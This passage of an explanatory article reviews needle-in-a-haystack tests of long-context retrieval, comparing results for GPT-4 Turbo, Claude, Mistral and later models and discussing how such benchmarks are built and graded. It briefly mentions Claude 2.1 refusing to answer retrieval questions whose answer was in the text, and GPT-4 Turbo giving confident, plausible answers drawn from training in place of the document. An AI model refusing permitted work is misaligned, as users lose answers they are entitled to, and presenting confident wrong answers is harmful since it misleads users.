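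GPT-4 Turbo graded each answer from 1 to 5, and these scores are the share of all available points, not the percentage of needles found. Even a model that got everything wrong would score 20%. If every answer received either a 1 or a 5, GPT-4 Turbo was right in about 60% of the San Francisco trials and 92% of the Thornfield Hollow trials.

Machlab and Battle concluded that the model had answered from its training instead of the text. In one failed trial, GPT-4 Turbo recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, Fisherman's Wharf and a ferry to Alcatraz, and didn't mention the sandwich. Errors of this kind disappeared in the Thornfield Hollow test, because the model had learned nothing about that place that it could give instead of the needle. This failure is worse for a user than Claude 2.1's refusals, because the answer looks good.

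Competition from what GPT-4 Turbo learned in training can't fully explain its San Francisco failures, though. They increased beyond 32,000 tokens, yet the model knew just as much about the city when the text was short. Perhaps the needle became harder to find as the text grew, and the model then answered from its training. The invented name may also have made the needle easier to find, because Thornfield Hollow appears only there, while San Francisco probably comes up elsewhere in essays about start-ups.

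The other models don't show a consistent pattern either:

| Model | San Francisco | Thornfield Hollow | PistachioAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (0125) | 68.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 90.5% | 94.8% | 98.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 98.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 97.4% | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 44.1% | 40.9% | 43.6% |

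Only four of the nine models did better with the invented town than with San Francisco. Machlab and Battle count Mistral 7B v0.1 as a fifth, but their figures show that it did worse. The evidence for interference from training is therefore strong for GPT-4 Turbo but weak for models in general. Their broader conclusion, that one needle can't measure a model's recall, is better supported, since a tester who had used only PistachioAI would have judged GPT-4 Turbo's recall to be perfect.

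Dhinakaran's GPT-4 results need another explanation, because no model had learned a random number for a city in training. GPT-4 still missed the number when it came early in a long text. The two teams probably used different versions of GPT-4 Turbo (1106-preview at Arize and 0125 at VMware), and neither tried the other's needle, so the perfect PistachioAI score could reflect either a better model or an easier needle. The PistachioAI needle may be easier because a fact about a start-up suits Graham's essays and the question repeats most of the needle's words.

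The VMware figures are also relevant to Dhinakaran and Jolley's claim that mixture-of-experts models are better at retrieval. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored close to Mixtral, even though it isn't a mixture of experts and is the same size as v0.1. Mistral had trained v0.2's base model on longer texts and changed how it handles distant words. Those changes could account for much of the difference that Dhinakaran and Jolley attributed to Mixtral's design.

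### Why the plain test stopped ranking models

In 2023 the test could separate GPT-4 from Claude 2.1 because both models missed many needles. Later models missed very few. In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the plain test on six leading models at 128,000 tokens, and almost all of them had near-perfect scores.

The same models differed widely on other tasks. In one, they had to answer questions from a large set of passages and cite the passages that supported each sentence of their answers. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 44.3 out of 100, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with downloadable weights, scored 2.9.

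Yen and colleagues also ranked 35 models by their needle scores and by their scores on realistic tasks such as summarizing legal documents. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation with the realistic tasks was 0.68 for the plain needle test and 0.78 for a set of RAG tasks.

A correlation of 0.68 is useful, but much of it probably comes from models that failed badly at everything. Most of the 35 models scored close to either 100% or zero on the plain test. The test could therefore identify models that couldn't handle 128,000 tokens at all, but not rank the rest.

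One variant of the test surrounds the right needle with similar decoys. With these decoys, the models' scores spread out between 0% and 100%, and the correlation with a test of questions about novels rose from 0.63 to 0.81.

### Several facts, linked facts and decoys

*Multi Needle in a Haystack* (Gola, 2024) describes LangChain's harder version of the test, which asks for several facts at once. Each needle names a secret ingredient of the perfect pizza. With ten needles in 24,800 tokens, GPT-4 Turbo listed only four ingredients, the last four in the text. It began missing needles near the start of the text at around 25,000 tokens, compared with 73,000 in Kamradt's single-needle test. A developer who relied on the single-needle result would have expected no trouble at 25,000 tokens.

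LangChain tested the 0125 version of GPT-4 Turbo, so the weakness with early facts remained after the update. The model did worse when asked for the first letter of each ingredient than when asked for the ingredients themselves. LangChain ran only three repeats and, like Arize, was promoting its own evaluation software, but the result fits Dhinakaran's reason for adding calculations to the test.

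Facts can also depend on one another. A contract may refer to a schedule, which refers to a definition elsewhere. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2024), in *Needle Threading*, reduced this to a long list of paired random codes. With short letters in place of the 32-character codes, a trial works like this:

1. The question gives the code A.
2. The model finds the pair that begins with A and reads the code next to it, say K.
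3. It finds the pair that begins with K and reads the next code.
4. It continues until no pair begins with the code it has reached, and reports that code.

Roberts and colleagues tested 17 models and estimated the longest text each could handle with at least 75% accuracy. They measured length in characters because different models divide the same codes into very different numbers of tokens. GPT-4o could look up a single code in 214,000 characters, the most its window could hold. When it had to follow a chain of five steps, its limit fell to about 7,000 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's limit fell from 169,000 characters to 4,000, and most of the other models couldn't follow five steps reliably even in the shortest texts.

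The prompts probably exaggerated this collapse. Roberts and colleagues did not encourage the models to reason, and in Arize's date test, GPT-4's score went from poor to perfect when it was asked for an explanation. The task would be easier for a model that wrote down each code as it went. Still, the experiment shows that success with one lookup is weak evidence that a model can do five in a row.

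In all these tests, the question contains words or codes that also appear in the needle. A model asked for the magic number for San Francisco can search for that phrase. Real questions often share fewer words with the text that answers them. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) gives an example from another benchmark. The question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

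Hong and colleagues wanted to vary how closely the needle matched the question without also testing general knowledge. They wrote eight needles for the same question, some closer to its wording and meaning than others, and hid them in texts of eight lengths. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, accuracy fell faster with length when the needle resembled the question less. The better models did well in short texts even when the match was poor, so these questions weren't too hard in themselves.

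They then added decoys to an easy needle. The question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one decoy gave the best advice from a college *professor*. A single decoy lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to say they could find no answer, while GPT models often gave a confident wrong one. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo differed in a similar way, with Claude 2.1 refusing to answer and GPT-4 Turbo giving sightseeing tips.

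Another experiment complicates Anthropic's account of out-of-place needles. When the haystack was Graham's essays, the models did better with needles about an unrelated subject than with needles that blended in, but the type of needle made little difference in a haystack of research papers. Claude 2.1's trouble with the sandwich sentence may therefore have been specific to that model and its training.

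Hong and colleagues also compared long prompts with short ones containing only what the model needs, which Kamradt's and Arize's tests did not do. They used 306 questions about past chats. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens and the relevant extracts about 300, and every model did better with the extracts. This supports looking up the relevant text first, but the extracts represent a perfect lookup, which a real program won't always achieve. The three authors founded or work for Chroma, which sells retrieval software and benefits if developers distrust long prompts. Chroma has published the code, so others can check the results.

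### Does the position of a fact still matter?

The later tests give little support to a general rule that facts near the beginning are the hardest to find. Roberts and colleagues found that most models became less accurate towards the middle of long texts. Hong and colleagues placed the needle at 11 positions and found that its position had no notable effect. Dhinakaran's suggestion to put the most important material late may therefore not help with other models.

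### Long texts in 2026

OpenAI now reports a harder retrieval test called MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model reads a long conversation containing several similar requests and has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. For example, the user might ask for a poem about rain eight times, and the model must return the fifth poem without confusing it with the other seven.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results from September 2026 for the version with eight needles:

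| Length in tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

GPT-6 Astra did almost perfectly on a much harder test, with texts up to about eight times as long as GPT-4 Turbo's entire window. Willison thought OpenAI might have "vanquished one of the ongoing challenges". The failures with long texts that Chroma and others found in 2024 and 2025 models should not be read as limits on models like this one.

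OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini, so it doesn't rank the three companies' models. MRCR may also soon stop showing improvement, as the plain test did, because models can't score above 100%. It also still tests finding and copying text, while a separate test, AA-LCR, covers reasoning over long documents. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, includes AA-LCR in the overall index it reports in *GPT-6 Astra (max)*.

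Prompting advice has changed less than the scores have. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2 and other current models, still recommends asking Claude to quote the relevant parts of a long document before it carries out the task, which is essentially what Anthropic's prefill made Claude 2.1 do in 2023. It also recommends putting long documents near the top of the prompt, above the question.

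The prefill no longer works on most current Claude models. Starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, a request that ends with the opening words of Claude's answer returns an error, though earlier models still accept it. Anthropic says Claude has become much better at judging when to refuse, and a clear request in the user's message should be enough. Anyone repeating Arize's comparison on a newer Claude model would have to move the nine words into the user's message.

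High scores on a single attempt can also hide inconsistency. A model that fails at random on 3% of tries has only an 86% chance of getting five in a row right. The choice of needle also affects the score, as Machlab and Battle found with GPT-4 Turbo. It makes sense to repeat a needle test with several needles and wordings, because a user's question may fail even when a slightly different one would work.

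### What the simple test is still good for

The plain test is still an easy way to detect serious problems. Yen and colleagues call synthetic retrieval tasks a "useful sanity check" during model development. A developer can run one at any length, with the application's own documents and prompt template. If the model can't find an obvious sentence at 200,000 tokens, there is little point in asking it to summarize a text of that length. The cause may be simple, such as software that cuts off the end of the text. A pass only means the developer can move on to harder tests.

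The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, includes a version of the test in its Inspect evaluations. By default, it uses 15 lengths, from 10,000 to 120,000 tokens, and 15 positions, according to Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*. Testers can change the lengths and positions, use more than one needle, pick a new needle at random for each trial and repeat every trial. These options address several weaknesses of the original test, which used one needle and ran only one or two trials per cell.

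The grading still needs care. Inspect's version has a language model grade answers on Kamradt's scale of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. (Averaging two such marks can give 40%, 65% or 85%, the partial scores on Kamradt's GPT-4 slides, but the scale doesn't account for the zeros.) In a trial run, two Mistral models each graded their own answers, and the medium-sized model unexpectedly did worse than the small one.

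The individual answers suggested why. One needle said that the Virtual Rocket Band was the first band to perform on the Moon. The model found the sentence and answered correctly, but the grader marked the answer wrong because no band has performed on the Moon. This happened more often with the medium model, so its lower score may have come partly from grading rather than retrieval. A text search like Arize's would have accepted the answer because it contained the band's name.
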